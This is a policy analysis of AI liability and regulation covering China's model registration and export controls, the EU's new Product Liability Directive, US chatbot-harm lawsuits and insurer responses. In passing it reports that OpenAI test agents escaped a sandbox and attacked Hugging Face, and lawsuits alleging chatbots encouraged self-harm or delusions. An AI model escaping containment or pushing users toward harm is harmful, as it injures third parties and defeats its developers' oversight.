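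Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing, and ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* sets out both views. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only register their assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan finds that regulators came to treat registration more like a licensing regime. Each description fits part of the system. An application built on an approved model can register easily with a local office, but a developer that must wait for the central CAC before launching effectively needs permission.

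The state can use the filings to hold back a service before launch and, afterwards, to check whether the product matches what the company declared. A live product must display its model name and its filing or registration number, so users and officials can see whether it is approved. App stores must verify a companion app's assessment and filing before listing it. The registry's public entries also give a picture of the industry, and Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* uses them to study which Chinese companies are building what.

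### The turn of late 2026

On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised to speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin reports that Wang also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. If the life cycle includes training and internal testing, these standards could cover the work that the 2023 measures exempt.

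Officials had made similar promises all year. In March the legislature's leadership promised only more research on AI legislation (MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026)). In May the State Council's annual plan called for faster work on a comprehensive law. Zhang's *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean* describes this as the first confirmation that China was drawing one up. On 31 July the planning agency had already promised to speed up work on the AI Law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). The November statement was more detailed, but Caixin reports no deadline, and the agency that made it does not pass laws.

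In mid-November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a policy change, and that the essay does not call for slower development.

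The essay had precedents. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) traces official concern about loss of control to a 2024 safety framework, developed further in a 2025 version, and reports that the government is turning these principles into rules for AI agents. A newer framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026). Beijing has also dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back (Thorbecke, 2026). So officials can take the danger seriously and still reject the slowdown that some Western researchers propose.

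China has moved faster on export rules than on a general AI law. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of export controls, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The draft treats access to a digital service separately from the transfer of the technology behind it, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

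Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, but exporters of some technologies have had to register in advance since the day it appeared. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) quotes the consultant Leonhard Xu as saying that this applies even to exports already under way. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. However, the trade publication Compliance Week reports that the ministry also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The controls restrict who abroad may obtain a technology but do little to make models safer within China.

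### What the speed buys

The clearest benefit of China's narrow rules is that they arrive quickly. China had a binding rule for public chatbots eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. Its rules on AI companions took effect ten months after an official framework named the danger. Just Security argues that the United States could learn from the companion rules because they treat emotional dependence as a risk for people of all ages, while American state laws focus on children and suicide.

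Speed also limits the harm from a mistaken draft, since regulators can withdraw a demand for perfectly accurate output within three months. But the ministries revise their system mostly by adding new measures and changing the underlying standards. The generative AI measures are still labeled "interim" after three years, and none of their 24 articles requires a review. Singer and Sheehan warn that relying on standards this way may leave companies with vague regulations and overly prescriptive technical demands.

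Officials also revise rules for reasons other than new evidence. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which policy shifts between control and growth as Chinese leaders reassess the country's technological and economic position. The softening of 2023 fits that account, because China was then trying to catch up with ChatGPT. If officials can quickly tighten a rule after an accident, they can just as easily loosen it when the economy slows.

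The early rules dealt mainly with the content AI produces for the public. Zou and Zhang find that the 2023 measures focus particularly on the safety and security of information content, and IAPP notes that they offered little guidance on autonomous agents. Whether a service needs a security assessment depends on its power to sway opinion or mobilise people. A model that is good at hacking but has few users could therefore raise less concern under that test than a popular chatbot that produces political content.

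People outside government and industry have few ways to challenge any of this. They can comment on a draft and, under Article 18 of the generative AI measures, complain to the authorities about a service. The measures give them no right to sue a provider, and Singer and Sheehan expect the CAC, not the courts, to drive enforcement of the companion rules. Relying largely on the regulator saves time, but the generative AI measures themselves contain no procedure for making it act on a complaint.

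It is harder to judge whether the system could deal with a catastrophic risk. Singer and Sheehan suggest that detailed technical requirements may suit large-scale threats better than liability, which may work best for continuing harm to individuals. China already requires a check before public release, and officials could add tests for dangerous capabilities without waiting for a statute. Compliance Week expects that officials would first restrict a dangerous model to controlled testing by agencies and trusted institutions, then allow monitored access with real-name registration, and perhaps later a weaker consumer version.

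The argument against relying on this checkpoint is that it comes too late and has mostly tested for something else. China's current five-year plan calls for "trigger-based regulation", which a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* explains as letting innovation proceed and intervening quickly once concrete risks emerge. This approach worked tolerably for AI companions, whose harms build up user by user, but it would not work for a model whose first serious failure was a catastrophe. Chinese developers also promote models with downloadable weights, partly because security teams can inspect and modify them (The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)). Nobody can recall such a model once it is released, so the CAC would have to find the danger beforehand.

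## Europe's new product liability law and the withdrawn AI liability proposal

The European Union has adopted the AI Act and rewritten its law on who pays when a product causes harm. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a person injured by a defective AI product can claim compensation from the maker without proving that the maker was careless, a rule known as strict liability. The Commission also proposed a companion AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over carelessness, but withdrew it in 2025.

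### A 1985 law for physical goods

The EU's first product liability directive, from 1985, suited goods such as kettles and car brakes, which leave the manufacturer's control when they leave the factory and rarely change afterwards. Under the directive, it was unclear whether software counted as a product, particularly if it ran on the seller's servers and the customer never received a copy. It was also unclear who was responsible for a system that was safe when sold but became dangerous later, through an update or through what it learned in use. The directive let a manufacturer defend itself by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale.

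*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new product liability law, acknowledges in its preamble that AI and other new technologies had caused legal uncertainty, especially over the word "product". It adds that injured people had trouble gathering evidence as products became more complex.

The new directive took about four years from proposal to application. The Commission proposed it in 2022. Member governments confirmed a deal in January 2024, Parliament voted for it in March and the Council approved it in October, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. Member states then had until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law. The published text kept the old directive for products sold before that date and applied the new one to products sold after it, so neither covered a product first sold on the day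 itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this error in May.

### What counts as a product, and who pays

The new directive counts software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, whether the software is stored on a device or accessed through the cloud.

The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not make a publisher liable for a mistake in an e-book. Courts will find this distinction hard to apply to chatbots. A company sued over dangerous medical advice could argue that the advice was only information, and the injured person would reply that the defect lay in the software that produced it. The injured person's argument fits the text better, because the exclusion concerns the content of digital files, while the preamble recognises that software can cause damage when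 it runs.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. A large developer that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services would find it hard to claim the exclusion, because supplying software for free can still be a commercial activity.

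Several companies can be liable for the same injury. If a toy maker builds another company's language model into a talking toy and a defect in the model injures a child, the family can claim full compensation from either company. A business that puts its own brand on somebody else's AI also counts as the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most frontier developers are, the injured person can also claim from the importer. None of these companies can use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

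Strict liability still requires a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". Courts consider what the public at large may expect, and a warning label does not make a dangerous product safe. Like the duty of care in the US Senate draft, this standard can adapt as the technology changes but leaves companies unsure what a court will demand. The directive does specify that a model does not become defective merely because its successor is better.

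### Defects that arise after the sale

Headphones with AI software that learns each wearer's habits and sets the volume accordingly might be safe when new but learn within a year to play far too loudly. Under the new law, the manufacturer can no longer avoid liability by showing that the defect arose later if the software is still within its control, which it is as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The law's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

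The same rule covers a faulty update and the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that stops while it is still able to provide them may have to pay for the resulting harm. If the wearer carelessly ignored a safety update, a court can reduce the compensation.

### Disclosure and presumptions

An injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Because the manufacturer usually holds the test results and logs, the directive requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. They can also make a company compile new documents and present them in an understandable form. These rules cover only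 the parties to the case, so a family that sues only the toy maker would have to rely on national procedure to obtain the model developer's tests.

The directive also tells courts when to presume something that the claimant has not fully proved. A court must presume that a product is defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it should;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
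- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If a claimant proves that a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. Proof may remain excessively difficult even after the company discloses evidence, for example because the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. In that case, the claimant needs to show only that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

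Breaches of the AI Act could help claimants under the second item on the list, but the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties, so claimants cannot rely on breaches of those duties before December 2027.

According to heise online's *Update for liability law*, the German engineering associations ZVEI and VDMA feared that these rules would force companies to reveal source code and design data, while the chambers of commerce and the German Bar Association objected to a de facto reversal of the burden of proof. The secrecy objection is weaker, since courts can restrict who sees a trade secret. The objection about the burden of proof has some merit. Legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid a reversal, and formally they did, but national courts often demand a high degree of probability, and lowering that to "likely" will let some claimants win cases they would otherwise have lost. The rule is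 intended to do this, and a manufacturer with good records can show what went wrong much more easily than its customer can.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a company does not have to pay if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company knew. According to the preamble, this includes knowledge that emerges at any time while the manufacturer controls the product. If researchers published a way to detect a flaw in 2028, a company that could still update its product would probably be unable to use the defence for an injury in 2030.

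The defence matters a great deal for frontier AI because developers often learn what a model can do only after release. It is in tension with the statement that manufacturers remain liable for unexpected behaviour. A developer could argue that nobody could have found the failure in advance. The injured person could answer that everybody knew such systems behave unpredictably, and that the discoverable defect was the lack of safeguards. If courts accept the developer's argument too readily, strict liability will do little for people hurt by new kinds of failure.

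Member states can depart from the defence. The law firm Covington (2025), in an overview updated in August 2026, lists nine countries whose laws or drafts keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft does not include it. The same undiscoverable failure could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Sweden.

### One product from 2027 to 2052

Suppose a shop sells the AI headphones in January 2027. A buyer normally has three years to sue after learning, or after the point when they should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Two longer periods set the outer limits:

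| Date | Effect on claims |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The headphones go on the market and the ten-year period begins |
| 2029 | A routine update leaves the period unchanged |
| January 2037 | Ordinary claims expire |
| January 2052 | Claims for injuries that were slow to appear expire |

The 25-year limit applies only where a personal injury emerged too slowly for the person to sue within ten years. Gradual hearing loss might qualify, if medical evidence supported it. A claim already in court continues after either limit passes. A company planning only to 2035 would cover about a third of this exposure. To defend a claim in 2050, it would need its test results from 2027 and perhaps a working copy of the old model.

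The expiry dates can also change, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one and starts a new ten-year period. The modification can come from an update or from an AI system's continuous learning. If an update in January 2031 gave the headphones a new purpose and a new risk that the original risk assessment had not foreseen, ordinary claims over the modified product would expire in 2041, and claims for slow-appearing injury in 2056. If a developer kept making substantial changes to a model, the final date could keep getting later.

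### Which countries were ready

A directive binds member states, which must pass their own laws to give it effect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, described this position less than four months before the deadline:

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
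| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the act in October, and the new rules apply from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). At least four countries were therefore ready by early December, and Reed Smith had expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to adopt their laws in the autumn too. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may have to rely on the old national law until its parliament passes the new one.

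The national versions also differ, although the directive generally forbids member states to adopt stricter or more lenient rules. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the broadest presumption easier to obtain. It adds that courts may have to decide whether that wording is lawful.

The directive contains some planned adaptation. Member states must publish final judgments from their higher courts. The Commission must collect these judgments in a public database and evaluate the directive by December 2030 and every five years after that.

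### Losses that the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves.

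These exclusions matter for AI because many of its likely harms are not physical. An agent that makes a bad purchase costs its user money but injures nobody. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses of its AI agent to the customer. The directive bans terms that limit liability, but only for the damage it covers, so the ban does not help that customer. A job applicant also cannot use the directive against a recruitment tool that discriminates. The customer and the applicant may both have claims under other laws, which the directive leaves intact, but its rules on disclosure and presumptions do not apply to those claims.

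A manufacturer is also exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A company that first uses its own system commercially within the EU has put it into service, so the exemption does not cover every internal model. But the exemption would probably have protected OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive anyway, because it is a company.

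### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, in which the claimant must show that somebody acted carelessly or broke a legal duty. Such claims can be brought against a business that uses AI badly as well as the company that made it. Companies as well as individuals could have relied on the proposal. It would have left national law to decide which kinds of loss to compensate, so it could have helped with claims for discrimination or, in some countries, financial loss.

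The proposal would have helped claimants in two main ways. Courts could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. They could also have presumed that a defendant's breach of a relevant duty of care led to the AI's output, if this was reasonably likely and the claimant had proved both the breach and that the output caused the damage. For example, a rejected job applicant might be able to show that an employer had ignored the instructions for its recruitment software, but not how this changed the applicant's score. Under the presumption, the applicant would not have had to prove that link. The applicant would still have had to prove fault, so the proposal was much more modest than strict liability.

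The Commission withdrew the AI liability proposal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also saw no prospect of agreement on the text. The break-ins of summer 2026 revived the dispute, and in October the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, split over it in Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Commissioner Virkkunen had made a similar argument at a summit in Dublin that month (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

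Kokalari rightly points out that parts of the existing rulebook are not yet in force, so nobody knows how well it will work. But the AI Act does not replace liability, because its fines do not compensate the people or businesses harmed.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green politician, compared AI to a phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay if it explodes in somebody's house. The new Product Liability Directive already treats an AI product that injures its owner in much the same way. More importantly, she called for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

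The 2022 proposal would not have done this. Its disclosure rules covered high-risk systems, a category based on intended use that would probably not include a research model under test. Its presumption of causation would have added little in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had traced the attack to its own testing. Reviving the proposal would help the rejected job applicant more than a company attacked by an escaped model.

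## American lawsuits over chatbot harms, and how insurers responded

The EU decided by statute that software is a product, but in the United States that question is mostly left to judges, who apply rules that earlier courts developed for cars, drugs and machinery. Families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots began suing in 2024. They have since won one important preliminary ruling and some settlements, but none of the cases below had reached a verdict by early December 2026. Insurers acted before any verdict, and since January 2026 they have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from ordinary business cover.

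### What a claimant must prove

Someone suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm the law compensates. Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but must show that the thing that hurt them was a product and that its design, manufacture or warnings were defective. California's courts treat a design as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

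OpenAI therefore gains a lot if courts treat ChatGPT as a service rather than a product, because suppliers of services are usually liable only for negligence. The company calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* notes that courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product. But the usual reasons for strict liability fit a chatbot fairly well. The company supplies one system to millions of people who cannot inspect it, and can spread the cost of injuries across all of them. The chatbot's answers do resemble a service, since the model composes each one for a single user.

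Causation is harder to prove, because nobody can observe how a particular teenager would have fared without the chatbot, whereas an engineer can test a failed brake. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide, with exceptions, as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation. In claims over violence against others, the attacker's decision comes between the chatbot and the harm. In a federal suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

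Companies also invoke the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, including through court judgments. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a lawsuit claiming that an Ozzy Osbourne song had led a young man to kill himself. If a chatbot's output is protected in the same way, a family could prove everything else and still lose. Another federal law, Section 230, protects online services from claims over what their users post. It is a weaker defence for chatbot companies because a chatbot writes its own replies.

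Claimants try to avoid both obstacles by suing over a product's design instead of its content. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes how this strategy worked against Meta in March 2026, when one jury awarded $6 million over social media harms. Half of that was punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, started using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters, soon after he turned 14 in April 2023. He killed himself in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology. She alleged that the app passed itself off as a real person and a lover, and that the company had recklessly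 released it to teenagers.

In January 2025 the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment has long barred claims that blame media companies for harmful speech, even where a minor died. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* sets out a further argument, that users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech and that Garcia wanted the court to order fundamental changes to it.

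Senior District Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue on 21 May 2025. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app had hurt anybody. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her central holding that the app is a product so far as the claims concern its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but, Futurism reports, allowed the product liability claims against the company, both founders and Google.

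Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", though she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive it (Free Speech Center). The free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises this as a cursory treatment of a defence that has protected other media for decades. The objection has some force, because a right to receive speech means little if the state can freely penalise whoever supplies it. However, the older cases concerned fixed works that a person had written for the public, and Conway left the question open for later evidence.

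The distinction between an app and the ideas it expresses will be difficult to apply. A missing age check is plainly a matter of the app's design and an opinion about death is plainly an idea, but training a model to agree with its users is harder to classify, because users encounter that design choice only through the model's words. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) observes that claimants now present bad outputs as faults in a system's architecture. If courts always accept that argument, the exception for ideas will protect very little.

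Lawyers also disagree about how much Conway decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the ruling left open whether the app is a product, while K&L Gates writes that the court treated it as one. The quoted text supports K&L Gates's reading, but the ruling came before any evidence was heard and does not bind other courts.

No appeal court reviewed the ruling. Defendants have no automatic right to appeal at that stage, and Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, the first major chatbot case produced no finding on defect or causation. Courts can update liability law without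 waiting for a legislature, but only if someone pursues a case until a court decides it.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases that joined it

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for schoolwork and killed himself in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself and told him how. They also allege that OpenAI put holding users' attention ahead of safety when it built the product, and that it failed to end dangerous conversations.

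In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said that the chatbot had directed the teenager more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

The hundred referrals could help either side. OpenAI presents them as a safeguard that worked, but a jury could also see them as proof that the system had detected the danger a hundred times and still continued the conversation. Earlier illness does not excuse a defendant who makes it worse, but OpenAI can use it to argue that the outcome would have been the same.

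On 3 February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court's order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) placed *Raine* and other cases, initially 12 in all, before one judge. Each case keeps its own facts and damages, but the judge can decide shared legal questions once. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, drawing on the claimants' motion. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involved minors, so parental controls would not address most of the claims. In four, the claimants argued that OpenAI was negligent because it had broken a statute.

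The local news site The San Francisco Focal reported 33 such lawsuits by 1 December in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest is from Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death and agreed to schedule posts that Mathias wanted to appear after his death. A free-speech defence is a less natural answer to that last allegation, because it concerns something the software did as well as something it wrote.

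The judge, Ethan Schulman, has not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If he agrees with OpenAI that it is a service, the families will be left with negligence and other claims that require proof of fault. Even if he rules that it is a product, each family will still have to prove that it was defective and that the defect affected the particular person in their case.

Some of the other suits involve victims who were not using ChatGPT themselves. First County Bank, as executor for Suzanne Adams, alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause a related case because of the state proceedings, but Judge Richard Seeborg declined in April 2026, Courthouse News reports. His ruling concerned only which court should hear the dispute. In the Florida State University suit, the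 widow of a man killed in the shooting argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### The states' consumer protection suits

State attorneys general took a different legal route. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Rinkerman (2026) notes that Florida's attorney general had also opened a criminal investigation into the company. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in its own courts. The eight states share outside lawyers, and their complaints have long passages of text in common.

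The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states allege that the company promised safety, especially to parents, while ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and helped people who were considering suicide or violence or failed to discourage them. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. They cite the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa makes OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate claim.

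Suing over deception is easier in one respect, because a state can generally enforce its consumer protection law by proving that a company misled the public. It does not have to show that a particular conversation led to a particular death, or that ChatGPT is a product. But the penalties go to the state, so a family still has to bring its own case to be compensated.

OpenAI replied that it has built safeguards for teenagers against self-harm, violence and sexual content, and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports OpenAI's figure that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. This average is little guide to the few who talk to it for hours, who are the people in these cases. The company also wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". That argument has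 merit, because the states want court-ordered safeguards as well as money (Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026)), and such an order would bind only OpenAI.

The states can follow their recent success against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. If OpenAI also settles, its competitors may copy its safeguards, as Meta urged its own rivals to do, but the courts will again have decided few legal questions.

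| Case | What courts have ruled | What remains alleged or was settled |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Most claims could proceed; no early appeal | Settled in January 2026 with no finding of fault |
| *Raine* and the coordinated cases | One judge will manage them | Product status, defect and causation all disputed |
| Soelberg federal case | It can continue alongside the state proceedings | Responsibility for the deaths disputed |
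| Florida State University shooting | No decision on dismissal as of the October filing | OpenAI denies any duty to warn |
| Florida and eight other states | No judgment by early December | Deception and misuse of children's data |

### Statutes that adjust liability

Legislators can settle some of these disputes in advance. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Hugging Face sued over the July attack, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents had acted on their own.

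The statute leaves other defences intact, so a company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was also at fault. Arguments about foreseeability will matter most with autonomous systems. OpenAI could still say that nobody expected its agents to find an unknown flaw and leave the sandbox. The claimant would answer that OpenAI had switched off the filters and was testing how well the models could hack.

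The federal AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would go much further. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. Businesses that deployed a system could be liable if they substantially changed or deliberately misused it. Developers could not waive their liability by contract. Unlike most federal proposals for frontier models, the bill would let states keep stronger protections.

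The act would settle the main question before Judge Schulman, but claimants would still have to prove causation, and the First Amendment would still apply. Congress had not passed it by early December. A competing proposal, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers disclose how the systems work and where they fail. That would encourage disclosure but leave professionals to pay for faults that only the developers could fix.

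### How insurers responded

Most businesses hold a general liability policy, which pays when they injure somebody or damage property. Older policies rarely mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay for AI harms that it never considered when it set the price. Insurers had the same problem with hacking, and called this unplanned coverage "silent" cover.

Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when they arise out of generative AI. A narrower version removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, and another applies to policies for finished products. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot gives a customer the wrong assembly instructions and a shelf falls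 on him. Under the broadest exclusion, the shop might itself have to pay for the injury, although its insurer would cover the same mistake in a printed leaflet.

Each insurer decides whether to attach Verisk's exclusions, so they do not amount to a general withdrawal. The Financial Times reported in *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (2025) that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer their own exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Berkley's proposed wording was far broader than Verisk's and would have excluded claims over any actual or alleged use of AI.

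The newspaper also quoted a broker at Aon who worried about correlated losses. Insurers can absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but they would struggle if one faulty model caused 10,000 losses at once. Insurers rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year. When thousands of businesses build on the same few models, a single bad update can cause losses at many of them together.

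Specialist insurers sell some of the missing cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, paying when a model falls short of an agreed standard. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that cover legal claims when a chatbot or other AI tool performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests customers' AI agents against its own safety standard before it insures them. If a business has to pass such a test to get affordable cover, the test works something like regulation that applies before any harm occurs, and the insurer can revise it whenever the policy is renewed.

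These insurers have little loss data. An insurer can price car cover from millions of past accidents, but the known AI losses are too few and too different in size for their average to be useful in setting a premium. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot misdescribed a refund policy. The same year, fraudsters used deepfaked colleagues on a video call to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Meta's $18 billion settlement concerned social media, but it indicates what a mass claim over addictive design can cost.

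Frontier developers are also hard to insure. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even the higher figure is less than 2 per cent of what Meta agreed to pay. The families' legal strategy may also make it harder for OpenAI to collect on its insurance, because general liability policies cover accidents and the families accuse the company of deliberate design decisions.

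### Harms larger than a company can pay for

Liability encourages care because a company that expects to pay for an accident will spend money to prevent it. This works only up to the amount the company can pay. Suppose an accident has probability *p* and causes harm *H*, and the company can pay at most *A*. If *H* is larger than *A*, society's expected loss is *p* × *H*, but the company's expected bill is only *p* × *A*.

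If a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $10 billion. A developer that could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt faces an expected bill of only $0.5 billion, a twentieth of that loss. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would save society $5 billion on average but save the developer only $0.25 billion, so a developer that looked only at its legal exposure would not buy it.

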